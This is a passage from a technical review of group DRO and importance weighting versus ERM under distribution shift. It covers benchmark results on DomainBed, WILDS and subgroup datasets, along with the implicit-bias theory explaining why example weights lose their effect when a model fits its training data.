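All these gains required someone to identify the spurious attribute and label every training example with it. Sagawa and colleagues tested how precisely the groups must be specified. On CelebA, they replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person is wearing lipstick, and added four attributes that should not matter: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair colour, these define 64 groups. Group DRO with the strong penalty then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

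Group DRO is more vulnerable when the examples within a group change. Its uncertainty set allows group proportions to vary but assumes that the distribution within each group is the same in training and testing. Jo and colleagues broke this assumption by limiting the blond men in the training set to those without glasses and the blond men in the test set to those with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original split. It was 91.7% after a milder change on Waterbirds, where the rare group contained waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in testing.

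## Do the gains appear on shifts taken from real applications?

The 2019 gains came from three datasets, each with one misleading attribute that was labeled on every training example. Three large benchmarks have since compared group DRO with ERM on a much wider range of data, including tissue slides, wildlife photographs, satellite images, online comments and clinical notes. Group DRO rarely beat ERM, and sometimes did much worse, when the test data came from environments absent from training. Both group DRO and fixed weights usually helped when the test data contained known groups in new proportions, but the size of the gain depended heavily on how the researchers chose the training settings and the stopping point.

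### When the test environment is new

Group DRO limits the loss on any mixture of the training groups. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the test data comes from an environment that is absent from training, and that the known groups make up the rest in proportions $q_g$. The test loss is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_g q_g L_g(f) + \varepsilon L_{new}(f) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\max_g L_g(f) + \varepsilon L_{new}(f).$$

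Group DRO lowers the first term on the right, but $L_{new}$ does not appear in its objective. In domain generalization the whole test set is new, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and only $L_{new}$ remains. Extra weight on the worst training group then helps only if it improves the model on the new environment. For example, blurred pictures from one wildlife camera may have the highest training loss, but fitting them better won't necessarily help with a new camera in another forest.

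For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested this case with DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets and nine training algorithms. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured average accuracy on the held-out domain. Group DRO treated each training domain as a group.

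Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm the same networks, the same random distortions of the training images and 20 randomly drawn hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times, including the search for settings, so their standard errors include random variation from the search. In total they trained 45,900 networks. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the settings were chosen using validation images from the training domains and when they were chosen using validation images from the test domain.

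| Dataset | ERM, training-domain validation | Group DRO, training-domain validation | ERM, test-domain validation | Group DRO, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 58.5 ± 0.3 | 61.2 ± 0.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 98.1 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 77.2 ± 0.6 | 77.8 ± 0.3 | 77.4 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 0.3 | 87.2 ± 0.4 |
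| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 67.7 ± 0.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 47.0 ± 0.3 | 52.7 ± 0.2 | 53.1 ± 0.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 41.6 ± 0.1 | 34.0 ± 0.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 65.5 | 68.9 | 68.4 |

When settings were chosen using validation images from the training domains, group DRO trailed ERM by 1.5 points on average. Three quarters of that deficit came from DomainNet, and the two methods were within 1.6 points of each other on each of the other six datasets. A plausible cause is that DomainNet's domains differ greatly in difficulty, so group DRO puts most of its weight on the hardest one. None of the other algorithms beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen.

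Most of DomainBed's shifts are changes of artistic style or artificial changes to digits. Koh and colleagues drew the ten WILDS datasets from real applications, with help from specialists in each field. For ERM as well as the other methods, they chose settings and decided when to stop training using a validation set that differed from the training data in much the same way as the test set did. The standard deviations in the table come from at least three training runs, and higher is better on every measure.

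| Dataset and measure | What changes | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species (macro F1) | new cameras | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 |
| Camelyon17, tumours (accuracy) | new hospital | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| RxRx1, altered genes in cells (accuracy) | new experimental batches | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, molecules (average precision) | new molecular structures | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 22.4 ± 0.6 |
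| GlobalWheat, wheat heads (accuracy) | new places and times | 51.2 ± 1.8 | 47.9 ± 2.0 |
| CivilComments, abusive comments (worst-group accuracy) | known groups, new proportions | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |
| FMoW, land use (worst-region accuracy) | later years, known regions | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 |
| PovertyMap, wealth (worst correlation, urban or rural) | new countries | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
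| Amazon, review ratings (accuracy at the 10th percentile of users) | new users | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |
| Py150, code completion (accuracy) | new code repositories | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.1 |

Group DRO scored below ERM on the nine datasets that involve new environments. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, especially on Camelyon17, where the standard deviation exceeds six points. The gaps on iWildCam, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150 are much larger than the variation between runs.

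FMoW combines both kinds of shift. Models are scored by their accuracy on the worst-performing region of the world, and every region appears in training, which should suit group DRO. But all the test images are from later years than the training images, and group DRO did not improve on ERM.

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues selected only datasets on which ERM's performance dropped substantially, and left out real applications in which the shift did little harm. WILDS therefore cannot be used to estimate how often distribution shift harms ERM in practice.

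### When known groups change in proportion

CivilComments was the only WILDS dataset where the shift consisted purely of known groups appearing in new proportions, and the only one on which group DRO outperformed ERM. The task is to recognize abusive comments, and the groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2%.

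Simple resampling may account for about 10 of the 14 points that group DRO gained on CivilComments. Two algorithms designed to make a network's internal features more similar across domains reached about 66% on the same dataset. Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their implementation, which drew examples from the minority domain more often.

Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms, including ERM, reweighting, resampling and group DRO, on 12 datasets. Reweighting balanced the groups by changing how much each example counted in the loss, while resampling changed how often each example was drawn. For each algorithm, the researchers tried 16 random settings and retrained with the best setting from three random starting points. They trained more than 10,000 models in all.

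The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when the training examples had group labels. For this comparison, Yang and colleagues chose models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the figures are optimistic for ERM as well as for the other methods. For MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17, the benchmark's summary table differs from its detailed results, and the table below uses the detailed results.

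| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 86.9 ± 0.7 | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 78.6 ± 1.0 |
| CelebA | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 89.7 ± 0.2 | 87.4 ± 0.8 | 89.0 ± 0.7 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 0.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 72.5 ± 0.0 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 70.6 ± 1.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 68.8 ± 0.4 | 72.3 ± 0.8 | 76.0 ± 0.7 |
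| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 71.9 ± 0.2 | 74.4 ± 0.2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 50.2 ± 3.8 | 75.7 ± 0.1 | 75.3 ± 0.5 | 74.5 ± 0.2 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 18.7 ± 2.7 | 60.5 ± 2.5 | 68.0 ± 3.0 | 72.6 ± 0.5 |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays from two sources) | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 19.4 ± 7.9 | 1.1 ± 0.5 | 19.3 ± 13.7 |
| NICO++ (objects in new settings) | 37.6 ± 2.0 | 41.9 ± 1.6 | 40.0 ± 0.0 | 37.8 ± 1.8 |
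| ImageNetBG (objects on swapped backgrounds) | 81.0 ± 0.9 | 81.0 ± 0.9 | 81.0 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 0.3 |
| Living17 (new kinds of animal) | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 10.3 ± 2.3 | 9.7 ± 0.7 |

On the first nine datasets, where every test group also occurs in training, all three methods beat ERM, by about one to 54 points. In the last three, the test data include combinations, backgrounds or kinds of animal that are absent from training, and the gains are small or negative. ImageNetBG and Living17 also have no attribute labels, so the methods could balance only the classes. These were already equal in size, so every weight was the same and reweighting gave exactly the same result as ERM.

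Group DRO clearly outperformed fixed weights on MultiNLI, MIMIC-CXR and MIMICNotes, but did clearly worse on Waterbirds and about the same on CelebA. The MultiNLI result agrees with the 2019 experiments, in which fixed weights also did not help much, but the Waterbirds result reverses the order found in those experiments.

All these methods become unreliable when a group is tiny, as in CXRMultisite. The task is to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one X-ray collection while 90% of the healthy patients come from another. The smallest group has 574 of about 338,000 training images. ERM classified 98.3% of test images correctly but none in its worst group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 19.3%, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points.

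Yang and colleagues trained the feature extractor and the final classifier separately to find out which part of a network benefits from balancing. Balancing the classifier's training data improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with class imbalance. Balancing the feature extractor's data changed these results by less than half a point. When one attribute was merely rare, balancing the classifier's data had no effect and balancing the feature extractor's data added 1.1 points. Neither helped with unseen attributes.

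### What a higher worst-group accuracy costs

Part of the improvement on medical data comes from the model predicting the rare class more readily. In MIMICNotes, the model uses notes from the first 48 hours in hospital to predict whether a patient will die, and about one patient in ten does. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, ERM had an average accuracy of 91.1%, and 63.1% of the deaths it predicted were correct. Group DRO lowered these figures to 76.1% and 25.7%, so about three quarters of the patients it predicted would die survived.

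ERM and group DRO ranked patients by risk almost equally well. The AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random patient who survived, was 85.3% for ERM and 85.0% for group DRO. Group DRO seems mainly to have lowered the risk score at which the model predicts death. A hospital could lower that threshold on a trained ERM model without retraining it, but none of the 20 algorithms in the benchmark did so.

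CheXpert shows a similar pattern. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points but lowered average accuracy from 86.9% to 78.9%, while AUROC rose only from 84.8% to 86.0%. The attribute labels (race and gender) did not help here. Group DRO scored 74.7% when it treated each class as a group and 74.5% when the groups also reflected race and gender.

On Waterbirds, by contrast, group DRO produced a better classifier overall. Average test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 88.8%, the AUROC from 91.0% to 95.5%, and the lower of the two classes' precisions from 60.7% to 70.9%. A different cut-off alone cannot raise the AUROC, so the model must have ranked the images better.

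### How model selection affects the ranking

The results of these comparisons also depend on the rule for choosing among trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM, group DRO and invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for learning features that support the same classifier in every domain. They used Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is linked to the label in a way that changes between domains. When the validation images came from the training domains, each method reached about 52% accuracy. With validation images from the test domain, ERM reached 58.5%, group DRO 61.2% and IRM 70.2%. A researcher who tuned on the test domain could therefore report a 12-point advantage for IRM over ERM that disappears when validation images come from the training domains.

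They also tried holding out each training domain in turn for validation. Group DRO then averaged 61.8%, compared with 63.8% for ERM. They concluded that any algorithm for new domains is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings, and that researchers should clearly mark results that depend on test data.

When the groups are known, a second question is who gets to use the group labels. Yang and colleagues ran their benchmark with three levels of access:

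- With no group labels, reweighting and group DRO treated each class as a group, and worst-class accuracy on the validation set decided which model to keep.
- With group labels for validation only, training still used classes, but the choice of model used worst-group accuracy.
- With full labels, training used the groups too, and the choice of model used the test set.

| Dataset | Method | No group labels | Validation labels only | Full labels |
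|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 69.1 ± 4.7 |
| | Reweighting | 71.9 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 86.9 ± 0.7 |
| | Group DRO | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 78.6 ± 1.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 62.6 ± 1.5 |
| | Reweighting | 69.6 ± 0.2 | 81.5 ± 0.9 | 89.7 ± 0.2 |
| | Group DRO | 68.3 ± 0.9 | 78.5 ± 1.1 | 89.0 ± 0.7 |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.2 ± 1.2 | 63.2 ± 1.2 | 63.7 ± 1.1 |
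| | Reweighting | 59.3 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.0 |
| | Group DRO | 61.5 ± 1.8 | 69.5 ± 0.7 | 70.6 ± 1.2 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 69.5 ± 0.3 | 66.8 ± 0.5 |
| | Reweighting | 64.2 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.2 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
| | Group DRO | 64.1 ± 0.8 | 69.3 ± 1.5 | 76.0 ± 0.7 |

On CivilComments, reweighting and group DRO scored below ERM without group labels. Selecting models with group labels on the validation set raised both methods to more than six points above ERM, and using labels on the training set as well added little more. On CelebA, about half of group DRO's improvement came from the validation labels. On MultiNLI, group DRO beat ERM only when group labels were available for training.

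The ERM results for MultiNLI also suggest how noisy this benchmark is. ERM scored 2.7 points lower when the researchers selected models on the test set, although selecting this way should raise a method's score if it has any effect. The most likely reason is luck in choosing the settings, so gaps of two or three points on this benchmark are weak evidence of a real difference between methods.

The rule for when to stop training can matter as much as the algorithm. Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules that use no attribute labels with the best possible stopping point, averaging over many algorithms. Stopping at the highest average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 10.2 points across the 12 datasets, with drops of 18.6 points on CelebA and 30.9 on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 2.4 points on average.

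Tuning may also explain why group DRO reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds in this benchmark, compared with the 91.4% Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. The benchmark's search varied the learning rate, the batch size and the step size for the group weights, but not the strength of the L2 penalty. Sagawa and colleagues tuned that penalty and also adjusted for group size.

### Better starting models

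Most models in the benchmark started from BERT or from an image network pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Yang and colleagues also tested ERM with other starting points, including one type of vision transformer, a newer design of image network. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.2% after pretraining on ImageNet-1K, 69.9% after pretraining on 14 million photographs, and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion photographs from Instagram. Group DRO reached 78.6% with the standard network, so ERM with the most pretraining data scored higher even though it did not reweight the training data.

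More pretraining data helped much less on chest X-rays. On CheXpert, the same three models scored 40.4%, 47.5% and 48.7%, far below the roughly 75% that weighting achieved with the standard network. Newer language models did not help on CivilComments, where ERM scored 66.2% with BERT and 63.1% with RoBERTa, a successor trained on much more text. These tests did not include group DRO or ordinary reweighting, so they do not show how much either would improve the stronger models.

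### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often repeat old baseline figures. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a method that combines a worst-group loss with a penalty on features linked to the spurious attribute. They compare its worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds with 78.6% for group DRO. But the group DRO figure comes from the 2023 benchmark, and the better-tuned version of 2019 had already reached 91.4%, so the apparent 13-point improvement depends on which result is used as the baseline.

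Park and colleagues ran the baselines themselves on a version of Colored MNIST. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 30.9%, resampling 72.2%, group DRO 73.1% and the new method 73.6%. As on the larger benchmarks with known groups, resampling and group DRO did much better than ERM and differed little from each other, but this dataset is artificial.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) examined harsher conditions, modelled on medical imaging. They used small training sets with very strong spurious correlations and kept the same correlations in the validation data. Group DRO and last-layer retraining generally did worse than three methods that use explanations of a model's predictions to find and correct its reliance on a spurious feature. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which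 adds altered copies of training images to break the spurious correlation.

To treat all methods alike, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the spurious correlation, whereas people normally use it from the start of training. If such a model already fits its training images, group DRO has little left to correct.

Delzer and Bender also did without the validation sets rich in minority examples that many earlier results relied on. They found that with so few minority examples, the choice of model and settings became unreliable. If a validation set has only five images from the rarest group, for instance, a single image changes that group's measured accuracy by 20 points, more than most of the differences between methods in the larger benchmarks. They also tested group labels from an automatic tool that groups images by the features that influenced the model's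 predictions. The tool worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance, which is when manual labels would be most useful.

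## Why do weights stop mattering once a model fits all its training data?

Weights often have no effect on a network that fits its training data. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO each give all perfect fits the same loss, so the outcome depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to reach one solution among the many that fit equally well. For linear models, researchers have proved that the solution it reaches depends on the training examples and sometimes on the starting point, but not on the weights. The proofs for deep networks are less complete.

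### Squared loss: different paths to the same solution

Consider a linear model that predicts $\theta\cdot x$ for an input $x$, where $\theta$ is the list of parameters, and suppose that it has more parameters than training examples. With the squared loss $\frac12(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$, example weights $q_i$ and step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,(y_i-\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

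Zhai and colleagues show in three steps why the weights drop out:

1. Every step adds some multiple of each training input $x_i$ to the parameters. The weights change the multiples but cannot add any other direction, so the total change always lies in the span of the inputs, the set of all their combinations.
2. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one point reachable in this way fits all the data, because there are $n$ multiples to find and $n$ equations that fix them.
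3. Those equations contain the inputs, the targets and the starting point, but no weights. If the training loss falls to zero, the parameters therefore approach the same point whatever the weights are.

Take two examples with inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and targets 1 and −1, and start with all three parameters at zero. After any number of gradient descent steps, the parameters have the form $a(1,0,1)+b(0,1,1)=(a,\,b,\,a+b)$. Fitting the two targets requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$, so $a=1$, $b=-1$ and $\theta=(1,-1,0)$. Other parameter values, such as $(2,0,-1)$, also fit both examples, but gradient descent cannot reach them from zero.

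The weights do change the path. With a step size of 0.4 and equal weights of 0.5, the first step leads to $(0.2,-0.2,0)$, and later steps continue in a straight line. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the first step leads to $(0.3,-0.1,0.2)$, and the third parameter rises to 0.24 after the second step before shrinking towards zero. The two models would give different predictions for a new input $(0,0,1)$ if training stopped early, but both approach a prediction of 0 as training continues.

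Weights do matter for a model that can only predict a single constant $c$, because it cannot fit targets of 1 and −1 at once. With equal weights, the best fit is $c=0$. With 3:1 weights, the model minimizes $3(c-1)^2+(c+1)^2$, which gives $c=0.5$. Training stops there because the weighted errors cancel, with three times 0.5 offsetting 1.5. In the model with three parameters, the errors can't cancel because the two inputs point in different directions, so training stops only when both errors are zero and the weights have no effect on them.

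A weight of zero is an exception because it deletes the example. If the second example has zero weight, training ends at $(0.5,0,0.5)$, which predicts 0.5 for the second input instead of −1. With a weight of 0.001, training would still approach $(1,-1,0)$, but much more slowly. Removing examples can therefore change a model when reweighting them does not, as Byrd and Lipton observed in their experiments with cats and dogs.

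### Weights that change during training

Group DRO changes its weights at every step, but the span argument does not require fixed weights. Zhai and colleagues therefore define a broad class of methods, generalized reweighting, that covers both fixed and changing weights. At step $t$, such a method gives each example a weight $q_i^{(t)}$, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

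For linear models with squared loss, the training loss provably falls to zero if the inputs are linearly independent, the steps are small enough and each training example's weight settles at some positive value. Any method that meets these conditions ends at the same parameters as ERM if both start from the same point.

Group DRO plausibly meets the condition on weights. Each update multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of that group's loss, so the total change depends on the sum of the losses over all steps. If the losses shrink by a constant factor per step, as they typically do in this setting, that sum is finite and the weights converge. Zhai and colleagues checked this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO converged to the same parameters, and the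 group weights levelled off.

Other forms of DRO may not meet the condition. CVaR, for example, gives no weight to examples outside the hardest fraction, so an example's weight can keep returning to zero. With squared loss, CVaR still ends at the ERM solution if its training loss reaches zero, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loss will reach zero.

### Logistic loss and the max-margin classifier

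Classifiers usually minimize the logistic loss or cross-entropy, its multiclass version. For a linear model with parameters $\theta$, an input $x$ and a label $y$ of 1 or −1, the margin $m=y\,\theta\cdot x$ is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once the model separates the two classes, further training therefore makes $\theta$ grow without limit. The direction of $\theta$ can still converge, and it alone determines the predicted class.

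Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that direction for unweighted training. If a linear model can separate the data and the steps are small enough, then after $t$ steps

$$\theta^{(t)}=\hat\theta\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the shortest parameter vector with a margin of at least 1 on every example. It points in the direction of the max-margin classifier. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the growing first term eventually determines the direction.

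Weights stop mattering because the loss has an exponential tail. When margins are large, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin. An example with a margin of 10 then contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. If the parameters double in size, the margins become 20 and 40, and the ratio rises to almost 500 million. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, affect its direction.

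An importance weight multiplies an example's contribution by a constant, which makes little difference to ratios that grow without limit. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simpler argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not move the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest points. The argument requires the exponential tail. Wang and colleagues proved that with polynomial tails, the limiting classifier depends on the weights.

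Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training. For linearly independent inputs, any method whose weights settle at positive values tends towards the max-margin classifier under logistic loss. Showing that group DRO meets this condition is harder with logistic loss than with squared loss, because logistic losses shrink only in proportion to $1/t$. Their sum over all steps is infinite, so the weights might in principle keep drifting. In the experiment on six digits, the weights did settle.

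### How slowly a weight fades

At large margins, a weight $w$ is equivalent to a fixed shift in the margin:

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

An example with a weight of 100 therefore needs a margin $\log 100\approx 4.6$ larger than an example with a weight of 1 to contribute as little. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021) studied a loss with both a weight and an added offset of this kind. They proved that both lose their influence on a linear classifier as its parameters grow.

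A shift of 4.6 matters less as the margins grow, but they grow only about as fast as $\log t$, where $t$ is the total training time. A case with two points on a line can be solved exactly. A positive example with a weight of 100 is at $x=1$, and a negative example with a weight of 1 is at $x=-1$. The model predicts the sign of $ax+b$, both parameters start at zero, and the loss is the exponential $e^{-m}$, which the logistic loss approaches at large margins. With very small steps that add up to $t$, the two margins are $\log(1+200t)$ and $\log(1+2t)$.

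| Training time $t$ | Margin, weight 100 | Margin, weight 1 | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.1 | −0.66 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 7.6 | −0.23 |
| 1 million | 19.1 | 14.5 | −0.14 |
| 1 billion | 26.0 | 21.4 | −0.10 |

The max-margin boundary is at 0, halfway between the points, and unweighted training places it there from the start. With the 100:1 weights, the margins soon differ by a constant 4.6, and the boundary moves back towards 0 only because both margins grow. After a billion units of training time, the weighted and unweighted models still label inputs between −0.10 and 0 differently.

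In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan bound the distance between the direction of the weighted model and the max-margin direction $\theta^*$:

$$\left\|\frac{\theta^{(t)}}{\|\theta^{(t)}\|}-\theta^*\right\|\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log n+D_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The weights lie between $1/M$ and $M$, and $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin. The vector $p^*$ contains each example's share in determining the max-margin boundary, which is zero for examples that are not support vectors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much the weights, scaled to sum to 1, differ from those shares. In the two-point example, both shares are one half, so the divergence is 0 for equal weights and about 1.6 for 100:1 weights.

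The weights affect the speed of convergence but not the limit. The bound is smallest when the weights emphasize the examples nearest the boundary, whether or not these are common in the test population. Importance weights chosen to match the test population may therefore speed up or slow down convergence. The formula shows what affects the speed more reliably than it gives the exact rate, because the proof in the appendix derives the divergence term for the squared distance.

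### When the data cannot be separated

The max-margin result requires a model that can classify every training example correctly. Suppose two examples have the same input but opposite labels, with weights of 3 and 1, so no model can fit both. The weighted logistic loss is lowest when the model assigns 75% probability to the label with the larger weight, compared with 50% under equal weights, and more training does not change this.

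Xu, Ye and Ruan proved a general version of this result for linear models. They divide the training data into the largest part that a linear model can separate and a remainder that it cannot. Training on the separable part makes the parameters grow in a direction that does not depend on the weights. In the directions spanned by the remaining inputs, the parameters converge to finite values that depend on the weights, so the weights have a permanent effect where the classes overlap.

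Whether classes overlap in this sense depends on the model as well as the data. Byrd and Lipton's networks, for example, could memorize the flipped labels of cats and dogs, so the data were still separable for those networks.

### From linear models to networks

Zhai and colleagues carried the span argument over to very wide networks with squared loss. In such a network, each parameter needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so the output stays close to a linear approximation around the starting point:

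$$f(x)\approx f^{(0)}(x)+(\theta-\theta^{(0)})\cdot\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x).$$

This is a linear model whose input is the gradient $\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x)$ instead of $x$. If the gradients for the training examples are linearly independent, only one reachable solution fits the data, as before. When all hidden layers of a fully connected network have width $d$, the weighted and ERM versions provably end up giving almost the same prediction on any new input of bounded size. With high probability, the difference is eventually at most of order $d^{-1/4}$, so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound.

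The near-linear regime is a strong assumption, because most networks learn new internal features during training. Zhai and colleagues analyse a version in which the last layer starts at zero, so the linear approximation amounts to training only that layer on fixed random features. They acknowledge that results from this regime may not transfer to ordinary networks.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed a model in which each training example has its own feature vector, which training can change freely. With squared loss and a suitable starting point, the features and the classifier approach the same values with and without weights. Weights can therefore stop mattering even when the features are not fixed. However, the model has no actual inputs, so it cannot show how a weighted network would classify new examples.

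Zhai and colleagues have no theorem for wide networks trained with logistic loss and no regularization, because the parameters grow without limit and eventually leave the region where the linear approximation is accurate. Their result for this loss covers only networks with an L2 penalty. Most experiments on weighted networks used logistic or cross-entropy loss, so the theory is weakest for the setting in which the effect of weights has been tested most.

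Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, offer a partial substitute that allows features to change. They study networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Many standard designs have this property if they lack bias terms, the constants added to a layer's output. Once the network classifies every training example correctly and its loss is low enough, the margin, scaled to remove the effect of parameter size, tends to increase. The direction of the parameters approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin.

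Their theorem concerns unweighted training, but the argument about repeated examples extends it to whole-number weights, because extra copies leave those conditions unchanged. However, many networks can satisfy the conditions, including some whose margin is not the largest possible, so the weights could still affect which one training approaches.

Xu, Ye and Ruan avoid the problem of inferior solutions by considering the best possible network under a penalty on parameter size. As the penalty shrinks to zero, that network's normalized margin approaches the maximum for any bounded importance weights. But gradient descent may not find the best network, and two networks with the same margin can classify new inputs differently. Soudry and colleagues point out that nonlinear networks have many equivalent max-margin solutions.

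The theory therefore allows for the exception on Waterbirds, where group DRO beat ERM although both fitted every training image. Such a difference would be impossible in a linear model trained to convergence.

### Training stops long before the limit

Even simple models can stop well short of the limit. Zhai and colleagues trained their linear model on the six digits for 10 million epochs with logistic loss. Training stalled when the loss became so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the gradient zero too. At that point, the directions of the weighted and ERM models were still about 0.06 apart, or 3.4 degrees.

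Networks also approach their limits slowly. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weights. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the size of its last layer's parameters only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Lyu and Li trained a network on handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs with a constant step size and reached a normalized margin of about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, so the constant step size had achieved at most 15% of the largest possible margin.

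The logarithmic rate agrees with Byrd and Lipton's finding that the most extreme weights took longest to lose their effect. But it seems too slow to explain why the effect disappeared so completely. Their largest weight, 256, corresponds to a margin shift of 5.5. After 625,000 updates, $\log t$ is only 13.3, so in a linear model the shift would still be about two fifths as large as the typical margin. This comparison is rough because it ignores the step size and the structure of the network, but it suggests that something besides slow convergence to the max-margin classifier made the weights lose their effect in those networks.

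The choice of optimizer also matters. *Contextures* (2025), a thesis that restates the theorems on generalized reweighting, extends them to Adam as long as the training loss converges to zero. That claim is doubtful, because Adam rescales each parameter's step separately and can leave the span of the inputs. In the example with three parameters and 3:1 weights, gradient descent first moves in the direction $(0.75,-0.25,0.5)$. Adam's first step has the same size in every coordinate, so it moves in the direction $(1,-1,1)$, which is not a linear combination of the two inputs. With equal weights, Adam moves in the direction $(1,-1,0)$ and stays within the span. Different weights can therefore lead Adam to different solutions that fit the data equally well. For logistic loss, Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent approached the max-margin classifier on a small dataset but Adam did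 not.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems assume very long training. They argue that in practice these methods fail to improve significantly on ERM even with early stopping, and cite DomainBed and WILDS. But almost all of those datasets involve new environments, where reweighting helps little anyway. The only exception is CivilComments, where group DRO did beat ERM.

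## Why do early stopping and strong regularization restore an effect?

The theorems showing that weights have no effect apply to a model trained without a regularization penalty until its loss reaches zero. Early stopping ends training while the weighted and unweighted models still differ. A strong penalty leads training to a different solution, which depends on the weights. Researchers must still choose when to stop or how strong to make the penalty, and they usually do so using validation examples with group labels.

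### The order in which a model learns its classes

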